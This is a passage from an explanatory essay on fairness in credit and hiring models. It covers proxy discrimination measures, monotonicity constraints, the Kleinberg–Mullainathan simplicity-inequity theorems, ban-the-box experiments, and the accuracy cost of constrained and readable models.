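The officers' average scores were 65 for group A and 45 for group B. Income accounted for ten points of this gap and the penalty for the other ten. In the blind model the averages are 61.25 and 48.75. That gap is 12.5 points, 2.5 more than income accounted for, so a quarter of the penalty remains. In a linear regression, the share that remains always equals R², the share of the variation in group membership that a linear model can predict from the other inputs. Here R² is 0.25. With dozens of inputs it can come close to 1, and then dropping the group column changes almost nothing, which fits what Gillis and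 Spiess found in their simulated mortgage data.

Some of the penalty has also moved to other people. The officers gave the member of group A who earns $30,000 a score of 50, but the blind model gives the same person 42.5. A certificate of monotonicity would not reveal any of this, because the score rises with income in both formulas.

The bank can restore the weight of 1 on income by training with the group column and deleting its term afterwards, as Agarwal and colleagues suggested for race. The economists Pope and Sydnor had earlier proposed a similar method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). Their method eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than a model without the contentious inputs.

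Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, tested two such remedies on records of defendants awaiting trial in New York City. They argue that excluding every input that correlates with race is hopeless, because nearly all inputs do. Both remedies substantially reduced the number of Black defendants in detention compared with commonly used algorithms. They call one remedy "minorities as whites", a name that suggests it learns the pattern from white defendants and applies it to everyone. In the bank's case, training on group A alone would also give 20 + income.

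Such remedies remove the officers' penalty but leave the ten points that come from income.

### Finding the part of a model that acts as a proxy

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, developed a way to search a finished model for proxies. They examine the intermediate steps of its calculation as well as its inputs, and put numbers on the two conditions for a proxy, association with the protected attribute and influence on the decision. If P is the value of a step and Z is the protected attribute, the association is

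1 − [H(P | Z) + H(Z | P)] / H(P, Z).

Here H(P, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair, in bits, and H(P | Z) is the uncertainty about P that remains once Z is known. The association is 0 if P and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The influence is the probability that replacing a person's value of P with that of another person chosen at random changes the decision. A model has proxy use if some step reaches a chosen threshold on both measures.

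One step in the lender's additive model adds or subtracts eight points depending on the postcode. Among the ten applicants, the uncertainty about postcode and group together is 1.72 bits. Knowing either leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the association is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72) / 1.72 = 0.16. A different postcode would reverse the decision for four of the ten applicants (Ben, Carl, Gus and Ivo), and a randomly chosen applicant has a different postcode half the time, so the influence is 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2.

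The association has to hold in both directions. Enough inputs taken together can predict almost any protected attribute, so a test that checked only for this would classify most models as discriminatory.

An example adapted from Datta and colleagues shows why the intermediate steps matter. Half the applicants in each racial group are keen to borrow, and half are lukewarm and less likely to accept an offer. One bank approves keen applicants from mostly white postcodes and lukewarm applicants from mostly Black ones. A second bank approves everyone from one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black postcode, and refuses everyone from another such pair. Both banks approve about half of each group, and at both, changing an applicant's postcode can reverse the decision. But only the first bank's calculation sorts postcodes by race. An auditor who thought to test only keen applicants could expose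 this.

Datta and colleagues' program calculates both measures for every expression in the model's formula. In one test, they removed sex from census data and trained a decision tree to predict high incomes, as a bank might. The program flagged the tree's first question, which was about relationship status, because two of the possible answers are "husband" and "wife". The program can also repair a model by replacing part of the suspect calculation with a constant, choosing the part whose replacement reduces accuracy the least. Here it kept the relationship question but simplified a later one about education, which made relationship status less influential.

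The result depends on how someone has written the formula. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements:

- A model that uses the protected attribute directly has proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a calculation that reproduces it exactly does not remove proxy use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
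- A model whose inputs carry no information about the attribute has no proxy use.

They therefore search the formula as written, so two formulas that always give the same decisions can get different verdicts. A dishonest lender could rewrite its model to hide a proxy, and they do not claim to prevent this. Their program handles decision trees, rule lists and linear models, but not neural networks. It can also miss a proxy made of many weak parts.

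Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solved this last problem for linear models. They count as a possible proxy any part of the weighted sum, including fractions of its terms:

P = α₁β₁x₁ + … + αₙβₙxₙ, with each α between 0 and 1.

The association of a part P is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the score. An optimiser finds the most influential part with at least a given association, which took less than a second in the reported tests.

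Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs that did not include race. The input most closely associated with racial composition had an association of 0.73. A combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. Someone who checked the inputs one at a time would have underestimated the strength of the proxy. Yeom and colleagues also explain why equal average scores do not rule out proxies. If a police department lowered the risk scores of some members of a disadvantaged group until the averages matched, the old model would still harm the members whose scores the department had not lowered.

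### The judgement that the measurements leave open

Yeom and colleagues' measures of association and influence cannot distinguish the bank's two regressions, 20 + income and 5 + 1.25 · income. In both, income has the same correlation with the group and accounts for all the variation in the score. Both therefore have an association of 0.25 and an influence of 1, although only the second formula contains part of the officers' penalty.

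A test that Tschantz describes tells them apart by training the model with and without the protected attribute and comparing the weights. The weight on income is 1.25 without the group column and 1 with it, so the extra 0.25 comes from using income as a proxy. The test is less reliable when two inputs predict the outcome equally well. Some training methods then split the weight between them, while others put it almost arbitrarily on one of them, and an auditor could conclude that either input is a proxy for the other.

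Even a correct measurement does not settle whether the bank may use income. Datta and colleagues leave that decision to a "normative judgement oracle", in practice people who judge whether each proxy is acceptable. After they removed sex from a small set of Japanese credit records, the strongest proxy for it they reported was whether the applicant had a job. They suggest a lender could defend this as a business necessity. Yeom and colleagues let people exempt one input in advance. In their approximation of a Chicago police model that predicts involvement in shootings, much of the proxy use for race came from gang membership, which they considered a plausible cause of that involvement. Someone who thinks the police record gang membership unfairly would not exempt it, and the optimiser cannot resolve that disagreement.

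### Who chooses the constraints

Choosing monotonicity constraints takes the same kind of judgement, but before training. Wang and Gupta accept that people can reasonably hold conflicting ethical views, and their two principles can conflict in lending. Favouring the less fortunate means that a higher income must never raise the score, and refusing to penalise good attributes means that it must never lower the score, so a model that obeys both principles has to ignore income.

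If the chosen direction is wrong, the model usually flattens the effect that the constraint forbids, and the people whom the real pattern would have helped lose the benefit. Under Wang and Gupta's constraint on school projects, a request for equipment for one blind pupil can never score higher than an otherwise identical request that reaches thirty pupils, even if donors would find the blind pupil's request more worthwhile.

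If adding a constraint lowers accuracy, the constraint may be mistaken or the records may reflect unfair decisions. In an example from Wang and Gupta, past reviewers marked down the most experienced job candidates because of their age. A constraint that experience never counts against a candidate fits those records badly because the reviewers were unfair. Someone has to find out how the records were produced to know which explanation is right.

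A model can also pass every test of monotonicity and still be unjust, even if a required direction agrees with the data. A lender might require that more years at the same address never lower the score. People who stay longer at one address may well repay more often, but the rule would disadvantage recent immigrants, and later training could not reverse the pattern even if the data changed.

Wang and Gupta say that the method works fully only if people identify and constrain every relevant input, and that it does not apply directly to inputs without a natural order, such as addresses. The lender could turn postcode into a yes-or-no input and require that living in South never lower the score. Gus would then score at least as high as Ben. But training might shift some of the effect of postcode to income and months overdue, just as the bank's regression shifted the penalty to income. An auditor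 who receives proof that a model obeys its constraints should also ask for the list of constraints and a version of the model trained without them. Comparing the two versions on the same applicants shows which applicants gain or lose from the constraints.

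## Whether simpler models harm disadvantaged groups

Rudin recommends models that are simple enough to read, partly because she expects people to find bias in them more easily. But *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) presents two theorems that suggest simplifying a model can harm a disadvantaged group. The theorems concern models that rank applicants for limited opportunities, such as jobs, loans or college places.

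### A college that stops reading essays

Suppose a college has 200 applicants with equal grades, 100 from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D. Merit depends only on the essay, and is 1 for a strong essay and 0 for a weak one. In group A, 60 people wrote strong essays, but in group D only 30 did, perhaps because group D's schools had less money.

To keep its ranking simple, the college stops reading the essays. Everyone now gets the same score, 0.45, which is the average merit of all 200, and the college has to choose by lottery. If it offers 30 places, it can expect to admit 13 or 14 strong applicants and 15 people from D. It could instead rank the 30 strong applicants from D first and hold a lottery among everyone else. All 30 places would then go to strong applicants from D, so the college would get better students and D would get more places. Here are four possible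 rankings, with the share of strong applicants and of D applicants among those admitted:

| Ranking | 30 places: strong | 30 places: from D | 90 places: strong | 90 places: from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 45% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Strong D applicants, then lottery | 100% | 100% | 57% | 61% |
| All strong essays, ignoring group | 100% | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Group A, then group D | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

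The last row shows a second problem. A college that has not read the essays but knows each applicant's group can calculate that average merit is 0.60 in A and 0.30 in D. If it cares only about merit, it will rank everyone in A above everyone in D, even the 40 people in A with weak essays. When it read the essays, it had no reason to look at anyone's group.

### The two theorems

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that both problems are general. In their model, merit f(x) depends on an applicant's features x but not on the group. Group D is disadvantaged in the sense that

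(number in A with x) / (number in D with x)

is higher for any features with higher merit. In the example, the ratio is 60/30 = 2 for strong essays and 40/70 = 0.57 for weak ones.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the rest, then scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average merit. Efficiency is the average merit of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who belong to the disadvantaged group, D. One rule improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number of places.

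The first theorem is that every simple rule has such an improvement if at least one of its cells mixes people of different merit. The second is that if a rule has a mixed cell and does not use group membership, adding group membership raises its efficiency and lowers its equity.

Group membership can even predict merit better than a feature that is part of merit. Suppose merit means having at least two of three skills, and 90% of group A and 10% of group D have each skill, independently of the other two. An employer hires half the applicants but can check only one fact about each. If it checks one skill, 91% of the people it hires will have merit, compared with 97% if it checks group membership.

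Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the first theorem by moving a few people up the ranking. A cell defined without regard to group contains the same combinations of features from A and from D. They take a small fraction of the cell's highest-merit D applicants and put them in a new cell. The new cell ranks higher because its merit exceeds the old cell's average, and everyone in it belongs to D, so both measures improve. They move so few applicants so that the rest of the old cell keeps its place.

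The harder case is a rule that uses group membership, so that each mixed cell contains only A applicants or only D applicants. Such a rule always scores some A applicant above a D applicant with identical features. If the true merit of those features is at least as high as both scores, a few D applicants move up. If the merit is no higher than either score, a few A applicants move down. If it lies between the two scores, a few people from each group move to a new cell with the correct score.

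The second theorem follows from the definition of disadvantage. Within a mixed cell that ignores group, A makes up a larger share of the stronger applicants than of the weaker ones, so the cell's A members have the higher average. Splitting the cell by group moves the A members up and the D members down.

These results require more than a lower average merit in D. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, average merit is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D. But D has the higher average both among people with a certain feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among those without it (0.05 against 0.047), so adding group membership to a rule based on that feature would help D. This is Simpson's paradox, as with the lender that favoured the poor in each of two states but not overall.

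### What the better model has to do

The improved ranking in the table's second row treats the groups differently. It puts strong applicants from D ahead of equally strong ones from A, who are left in a lottery with people who wrote weak essays. The obvious alternative to the simple rule, reading all the essays and ignoring group, cuts D's share of the places from half to a third. In a similar example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, D sometimes gets fewer places under a ranking by true merit than under the simple rule, even when the ranking breaks ties in D's favour.

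They defend the use of group membership by arguing that disadvantage is often a matter of geography or schooling, which institutions may lawfully consider, and that lawmakers need to know the drawbacks of banning its use. A lender that preferred one race among equally good applicants, however, would be engaging in disparate treatment.

In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Sushant Agarwal later proved, without assuming that D is disadvantaged, that the first result holds for rules that ignore group. He also replaced equity, which is highest when D gets every place, with a weighted count of errors. Errors that hurt D, such as rejecting a strong D applicant, count at least as much as errors that hurt A. Under this measure, a perfectly accurate rule is also perfectly fair, so reading all the essays and offering 90 places would be ideal, even though D would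 get only a third of the places.

Without the assumption of disadvantage, though, nothing in the argument distinguishes D from A. The college could instead rank the 60 strong applicants from A first, which would also beat the lottery on merit but would leave D with fewer places. The first theorem therefore shows that a simple rule discards information that someone could use to help D, but not that a college or lender that adopts a more complex model will use it that way. The proof also guarantees only a small improvement.

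### Which restrictions count as simplification

Dropping a variable and using a shallow decision tree both fit the definition directly. A rule list may not, because it can leave an "everyone else" group that no fixed set of features describes. However, a wider version of the first theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership and puts people of different merit in the same cell, giving each of them the cell's average. If postcode helps predict repayment, a lender that deletes it to protect group B also simplifies its model, and gains a reason to look for other signs of group membership.

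A monotone network that keeps every variable can give each applicant a different score, so the definition doesn't cover it. The definition does partly apply where the constraint flattens a real pattern. If people with four overdue months repay more often than people with two, giving both groups their average score puts them in a mixed cell.

Additive models need a separate argument. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models, which are the simplest additive models, and Agarwal says his framework does not cover them. A weighted sum can take as many different values as true merit does, and a score need not equal the average merit of the people who receive it. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main example, merit is high only for applicants who have both of two features, and close to zero for everyone else. A sum of two curves gives the wrong values here,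 but it can still rank everyone correctly and so admit the same people as a ranking by true merit. A model that kept only the first feature would give the same score to people of very different merit.

### Hiding criminal records from employers

Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, a policy known as "ban the box". Employers may still check later, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional offer in New York City. Supporters hoped the policy would especially help Black men, who are more likely to have records. But employers, like the college, lost a piece of information that differs between groups.

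Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested how employers responded when they could no longer ask about criminal records on job applications. They sent nearly 15,000 fictitious online applications for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction, a one-year gap in employment, or a GED instead of a high school diploma.

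Autor (2025), in *Crime, policy, and prejudice*, summarises the callback rates at companies that asked about records until the law stopped them:

| Applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with a record | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| White, with a record | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| Black, no record | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White, no record | 14.1% | 14.8% |

White applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards, as the gap grew from 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points. The gap hardly changed at companies that had never asked about records, so the laws are a likely cause. Black applicants without a record lost the most, like the strong essay writers in group D. The average callback rate for Black applicants barely changed, from 10.7% to 10.4%. The gap widened mostly because white applicants, especially those with records, got more callbacks.

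Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite this experiment as a parallel to their second theorem, and it supports the warning that people who lose a relevant fact may rely on group membership instead. But the theorem assumes that decision-makers know the true averages. The published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), concludes that employers probably relied on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates. A GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, and employers may lawfully consider it, yet they did not become significantly less likely to call back applicants with a GED. Employers who only wanted the best prediction, as in the theorem, would have used that information.

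The experiment doesn't test the first theorem, because it didn't compare a simple hiring rule with a better complex one. It also involved people who could see applicants' names. A model that receives neither names nor race can adjust for a missing feature only by giving more weight to other inputs, some of which may be proxies for race.

The evidence on employment, as opposed to callbacks, is mixed. EconoFact reports an estimate by the economists Doleac and Hansen that the policy reduced employment of young Black men without a college degree by 5.1%. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected errors in their coding of the laws and found a similar effect in one national survey, but no significant effect in another, much larger one. Other policies provide some support for the general pattern. According to EconoFact, Black job-seekers were 7% to 16% less likely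 to find work after laws stopped employers from checking credit histories.

In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I*, Zatz argues that critics of ban-the-box laws misplace the blame, even if the social science is right. Hiring by race is illegal whether or not an employer knows about an applicant's criminal record.

### Replies from defenders of simple models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's improvement requires knowing which members of a cell have more merit. In the example, the college can learn this by reading the essays. A lender has to estimate merit from past loans, and if those records are noisy, a complex model may separate applicants by chance rather than merit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that learning methods often choose simpler models because these predict better on new cases. Rudin can therefore accept the theorem and reply that many lenders cannot find the better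 model in practice.

People also have to trust the better model. A researcher who builds simple models told AIhub that experts can criticise a model they understand, and that this leads to better models. A loan officer who reads a rule list may notice that it ignores something important about applicants from group D and ask for another rule. The theorem leaves out this benefit because it compares finished models. It also compares each simple model with a more complex one, whereas a lender can choose among many simple models. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate how fair or how sparse nearly optimal models can be without listing them all.

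People may also change their behaviour in response to a rule, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan treat applicants' features as fixed. In the model in *Ban The Box?* (Patty and Penn, 2022), workers decide whether to become qualified, knowing how employers will hire. Fewer members of the disadvantaged group can qualify easily. An employer who cannot see which group workers belong to has to apply one standard to everyone, and that standard affects how many people choose to qualify. Hiding group membership can therefore help both employers and workers, hurt both, or help either at the other's expense. If employers can measure skills very precisely, hiding it helps disadvantaged workers where most of the population can qualify easily, but hurts them where few can.

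Another remedy is to collect better information about the people whom a simple score serves worst. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that more precise information about the group with the lower average can eliminate the gap in how often deserving applicants succeed. The college could produce the improved ranking in the second row of the table by reading only the essays from group D. Similarly, a lender could ask applicants with little credit history for more documents and still decide with a short list of rules.

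## How much accuracy restrictions cost

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a simplified model can be improved, but not by how much. For monotonicity constraints in lending, someone has measured the loss. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained models to predict default with and without constraints and compared them on the same borrowers. The price is the relative loss in AUC:

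price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints.

If the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.78, the relative drop is 2.5%. A negative drop means that the constraints improved the model. These percentages understate the effect, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. In this example, the model's advantage over random guessing falls from 0.30 to 0.28, a drop of nearly 7%.

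### The price of a fixed direction

Koklev's models are boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. To keep such a model monotone, the software rejects any split that would move the prediction the wrong way. Koklev used three popular programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) on five public datasets. Each constrained model had the same training data, inputs and range of possible settings as its unconstrained counterpart. Koklev then resampled the test cases 1,000 times to see how much the loss of accuracy varied by chance.

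The table gives averages over the three programs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). It matters to a lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates instead of only ranking applicants.

| Data | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
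| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Across the fifteen combinations of program and dataset, the effect of the restrictions on AUC ranged from a 0.5% gain to a 2.9% loss. On the two largest datasets, the loss never exceeded 0.2%. The Lending Club result is especially reassuring because the restrictions barely lowered AUC even though the training loans date from 2015 or earlier and the test loans from 2017 and 2018.

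The Polish data are the exception. The task was to predict which companies would go bankrupt, and fewer than 5% did. The AUC fell by only 2.4%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rare bankruptcies, fell by 14% to 16%.

Koklev suspects that the Polish models had too many constraints for the number of records. But the German models had about as many per record (4 for 700, compared with 41 for 7,352) and lost far less accuracy on average. The German figure is very uncertain, though, because there were only 300 test borrowers. The loss for XGBoost could plausibly be anything from −1.0% to 3.2%.

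Koklev also trained XGBoost with every direction reversed, so that a higher income, for example, could only raise the predicted risk. The average loss of accuracy rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit from 0.2% to 21.2%. Where the original constraints reduced accuracy only slightly, it was therefore because their directions mostly agreed with the data, not because the constraints had no effect. On the Polish data, however, the reversed directions reduced accuracy only 1.6 times as much as the supposedly right ones. Koklev attributes this to the structure of that dataset, but also advises lenders to reconsider any constraints that reduce accuracy about as much as reversed ones. By that advice, someone should check the 41 Polish directions again.

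### From trees to networks

None of these models is a neural network. Part of the accuracy loss would be the same for any model, because if risk falls somewhere as late payments rise, no monotone model can represent that. The rest depends on how the designer imposes the constraint, and rejecting splits in a tree is very different from forbidding negative weights in a network. Koklev's results suggest that enforcing sensible directions in credit data need not reduce accuracy much, but they can't show how much a particular network would lose. Mikulincer and Reichman's proof that some monotone functions need exponentially larger networks when negative weights are forbidden is a reason for caution.

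Accuracy can depend more on the choice of design than on the constraint itself. Sartor and colleagues compared several monotone methods, and accuracy on a small heart disease dataset ranged from 75% for a min-max network like Sill's to 94% for their own design. On loan defaults it ranged only from 63.7%, for constrained XGBoost, to 65.4%. They didn't include an unrestricted network, so their results rank the methods but don't show how much accuracy is lost to the constraint.

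Chen and Ye's monotone additive network lost no accuracy on the Taiwanese records, where Koklev's trees lost 1.1%. But Chen and Ye's networks were tiny, so the restrictions had less flexibility to remove.

Tan ran a larger comparison on simulated credit histories, using recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a history one month at a time and carries a summary forward. Tan's monotone version carries two numbers, a recent level and a peak:

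level = α · (previous level) + g(this month's figure),

peak = max(previous peak, h(this month's figure)).

The monthly figure can be any measure where a higher value means more risk, such as the amount overdue. Training sets the increasing functions g and h and the number α, which lies between 0 and 1. If α is ½ and g and h leave their inputs unchanged, a borrower who was overdue by $400, $0 and $200 in successive months has levels of 400, 200 and 300 and a peak of 400. Raising any month's figure can't lower the final level or the peak, and raising either of those can't lower the risk score.

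On five simulated patterns, with 50,000 training histories each, the monotone network's AUC was between 0.0004 lower and 0.0023 higher than that of the better of two unrestricted networks, an ordinary recurrent network and an LSTM, which has a more elaborate memory. Every true pattern was monotone, but the unrestricted networks moved the score in the wrong direction in about 40% of Tan's tests, some of which involved searching for failures.

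The tie in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because Tan generated the outcomes from much the same levels and peaks that the monotone network calculates. When the outcome depended instead on the longest run of bad months, or on what happened early in the history, the network did worse until Tan added a third summary designed for the purpose. A model can therefore lose accuracy because its summary is too narrow, even where requiring monotonicity does not reduce accuracy.

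The simulations also showed a weakness of trees, which give the same score to everyone beyond their last split. When Tan made the test histories much worse than any in training, the tree models' scores leveled off, while the monotone network still ranked the worst cases.

### What strict rules cost on real credit histories

Another paper, *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026), uses real records, including those of 458,913 American Express customers with up to 13 monthly statements each. Its measure of performance for these customers isn't the AUC. It averages a related ranking measure with the share of defaulters whom the model places among the riskiest 4%. These are approximate results for randomly chosen test customers:

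| Inputs | Directions fixed | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 188 features of the statements | none | 0.783 |
| Only the 87 with a clear direction | all | 0.769 |
| 15 summaries, one per type of record | all | 0.693 |
| 15 summaries and 3 recurrent features | all | 0.698 |

The strictest lender in this table loses far more accuracy than Koklev's did, but mostly because it discards information. Even the step from 0.783 to 0.769 removes 101 inputs as well as constraining the other 87, so it overstates how much accuracy the constraints alone would lose. The recurrent features recovered about 5% of the loss in the third row, but made no measurable difference when added to the unrestricted model. The final model in every row is again a set of boosted trees, and the network supplies only three of its inputs.

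Tan also measured how much performance depended on volatility, the amount a customer's balance swings from month to month. Customers with volatile balances tend to be riskier. But raising the balance in the lowest month makes a history smoother, so a model that treats volatility as a sign of risk can predict a lower risk when a balance rises. Strict monotonicity in the monthly figures forbids this, so the 15 summaries in the table, which each used volatility, weren't strictly monotone. Removing volatility lowered performance by about 0.01.

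A monotone model can also be improved without losing its guarantee. Tan trained models on mortgages issued up to 2005 and tested them on mortgages from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis. In one version, unemployment and house prices could change how quickly the effect of a borrower's past arrears faded and how much weight new arrears received. The guarantee still held because it covers the borrower's arrears, not the state of the economy.

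The AUC was higher than that of a monotone model without these features, by 0.015 to 0.021 on loans from Fannie Mae, one of the two big government-backed mortgage companies, and by 0.006 to 0.013 on loans from the other, Freddie Mac. The Fannie Mae gain is about 2% of the AUC, which is larger than the loss from Koklev's constraints on every dataset except the Polish one. Giving the same two economic series to the trees as ordinary inputs made the predictions slightly worse.

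### Readable models against the strongest ones

Making a model readable usually restricts it more than fixing the direction of a few inputs' effects does. Agarwal and colleagues' additive network was less accurate than an unrestricted one on both credit scores and house prices. Recent comparisons more often include the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from boosted trees and can also model the joint effects of some pairs of inputs.

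*TabArena* (2025), an ongoing comparison of methods for data in tables, gives each method a chess-style rating. The best network had 1,569 points, the boosted trees of LightGBM 1,532 and the explainable boosting machine 1,292. On the usual chess scale, the 277-point gap between the network and the explainable boosting machine means that the network would do better on about five datasets in six. *TabArena* also reports that, on average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 6.4% less than the network.

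Restricted networks now face stronger competition from pretrained tabular models, which are large networks already trained on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A lender gives such a model the files of past borrowers and new applicants, and it predicts repayment without any further training. *TabAbax* (2026) reports results for 41 methods on 98 classification datasets. The best pretrained model won 81% of its comparisons with other methods, compared with 46% for tuned XGBoost and 26% for a tuned linear model.

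The lead is smaller on credit data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The best pretrained model averaged an AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional method. The advantage was largest where records or defaults were scarce. A lender whose restrictions rule out pretrained models gives up this gain on top of any loss of accuracy that Koklev measured.

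Sometimes a readable model is about as accurate as an unrestricted one. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that predict heart disease from a health survey. On 88,413 test respondents, the readable model, an explainable boosting machine, had an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8432 for an ordinary neural network and 0.8440 for a pretrained model. It scored everyone in a tenth of a second, while the pretrained model took about 19 minutes. Target leakage means that the inputs give away the answer, which can make one published model look much better than another for reasons unrelated to the type of model.

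A lender can't easily predict which of these cases it is in. Billa et al. compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the best at predicting quantities. In classification, which includes predicting default, no method was consistently best, and standard measures of a dataset's complexity didn't help to choose one. A lender that has tried only one readable method therefore doesn't know how much accuracy it has to give up for a readable model.

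### Why a readable model may be among the good ones

A sum of curves can tie with a network many times its size. Rudin would point to the Rashomon set, the group of models with nearly equal accuracy, some of which may happen to be simple. Repayment depends partly on lost jobs and illnesses that no file could predict, which limits the accuracy of every model. The inputs also overlap, so one formula can use late payments where another uses the share of a credit limit that someone has borrowed.

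Small test sets make even more models look equally accurate. If a model classifies 75% of 300 borrowers correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences people argue about.

Even when many models are accurate, there may be no readable one among them. Suppose a machine fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open. Infinitely many networks with different weights can predict this perfectly. No additive model, which sums a separate score for each valve, can do so. Its scores for the two dangerous states must add up to the same total as its scores for the two safe ones, so it can't score both dangerous states higher than both safe ones. A list of two rules would work, so whether people find an accurate, readable model also depends on which readable form they try.

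More test data can also reveal a difference between models that seemed equally accurate. With Lending Club's 225,277 test loans, the standard error is below a tenth of a point, and a lender of that size may care about very small differences. Tan calculated that the Fannie Mae improvement of 0.015 to 0.021 in AUC was worth 10 to 27 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of defaulted balance for a lender that approves 80% of applicants.

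Models with similar accuracy can also disagree about individuals, as the lender's network and rule list did about Dora. In the heart disease study, the readable model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the boosted trees but only 0.83 with those of the pretrained models. Some of that difference may come from how the models spread out their probabilities rather than how they rank people.

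### Images and text

All these results concern tables. Each column in a table has a meaning and often a natural direction, but a pixel has neither. If a network's score for "liver" could only rise as each pixel became brighter, a completely white picture would score at least as high as any picture of a liver. Choosing the direction separately for each pixel wouldn't help, because some other meaningless picture would then get the top score. Word counts have the same problem, because a word's effect depends on the words around it.

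Designers can restrict concepts or hidden features instead, but the loss of accuracy varies widely, from none for Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks on knee X-rays to 14 percentage points for MonoNet on images of organs. Unrestricted networks are also much harder to beat on images than on tables. Baesens and colleagues describe deep learning as the undisputed leader for language and images, whereas boosted trees long had the advantage on tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds additive models competitive on tables, particularly small ones, but weaker where the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. Classifying an image depends almost entirely on such combinations.

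### When a constraint improves the predictions

A constraint can raise accuracy if its direction is right and the data are noisy. Suppose the true default rate is 30% for people two months overdue and 35% for people three months overdue. A lender's files contain 80 people in the first group, of whom 24 defaulted, and 20 in the second, of whom 5 did:

| Months overdue | True rate | Rate in the files | Closest monotone rate |
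|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| 3 | 35% | 25% | 29% |

In the files, a third month seems to make people safer. The constraint forbids this, so the closest permitted estimates pool the two groups, which had 29 defaults among 100 people. The error for the first group rises by one point, but the error for the second falls from ten points to six. Weighted by the number of people, the total squared error falls from 2,000 to 800.

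If the true rates obey the constraint, the correction can't increase the total squared error, whatever the numbers are. This is because the sets of rates that obey the constraint form a convex set, and moving an estimate to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any point in the set. If the true rates don't obey the constraint, the correction can increase the error, and collecting more data won't remove the error that the constraint causes.

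On large datasets, an unrestricted model can usually learn the right direction for itself, so a correct constraint adds little. Gains should therefore be most common on small datasets with well-chosen directions. Koklev's results are only weak evidence for this. CatBoost's AUC on the German data was 0.5% higher with constraints, but that could easily be chance. The only statistically significant improvement was 0.2% in CatBoost's Brier score on Lending Club.

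### When the records are wrong

These studies all measure accuracy as agreement with recorded outcomes, and the records may be biased. Suppose a lender's staff wrongly recorded 10 out of 100 borrowers as defaulters, and all 10 were recent immigrants. An unrestricted model reproduces the staff's mistakes and matches all 100 records. A constrained model that can't penalise a short time at an address classifies all 100 people correctly but matches only 90 records. The constraint seems to reduce accuracy by 10%, but it actually increases the number of people classified correctly from 90 to 100, or by 11%. Testing on more records from the same staff would repeat the error.

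Real records can also change their meaning without anyone intending to discriminate. Tan tested models on American mortgages issued in 2020 and 2021, after unemployment had briefly reached 14.8%. Recorded default rates for those two years were only 0.68% and 1.00%, close to the rates for 2015 and 2016. Booming house prices helped keep defaults low, but a relief law had also let borrowers postpone payments, which changed how lenders recorded missed ones. A model that correctly identified households in trouble could therefore have scored as less accurate.

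## Whether people find discrimination by reading a restricted model

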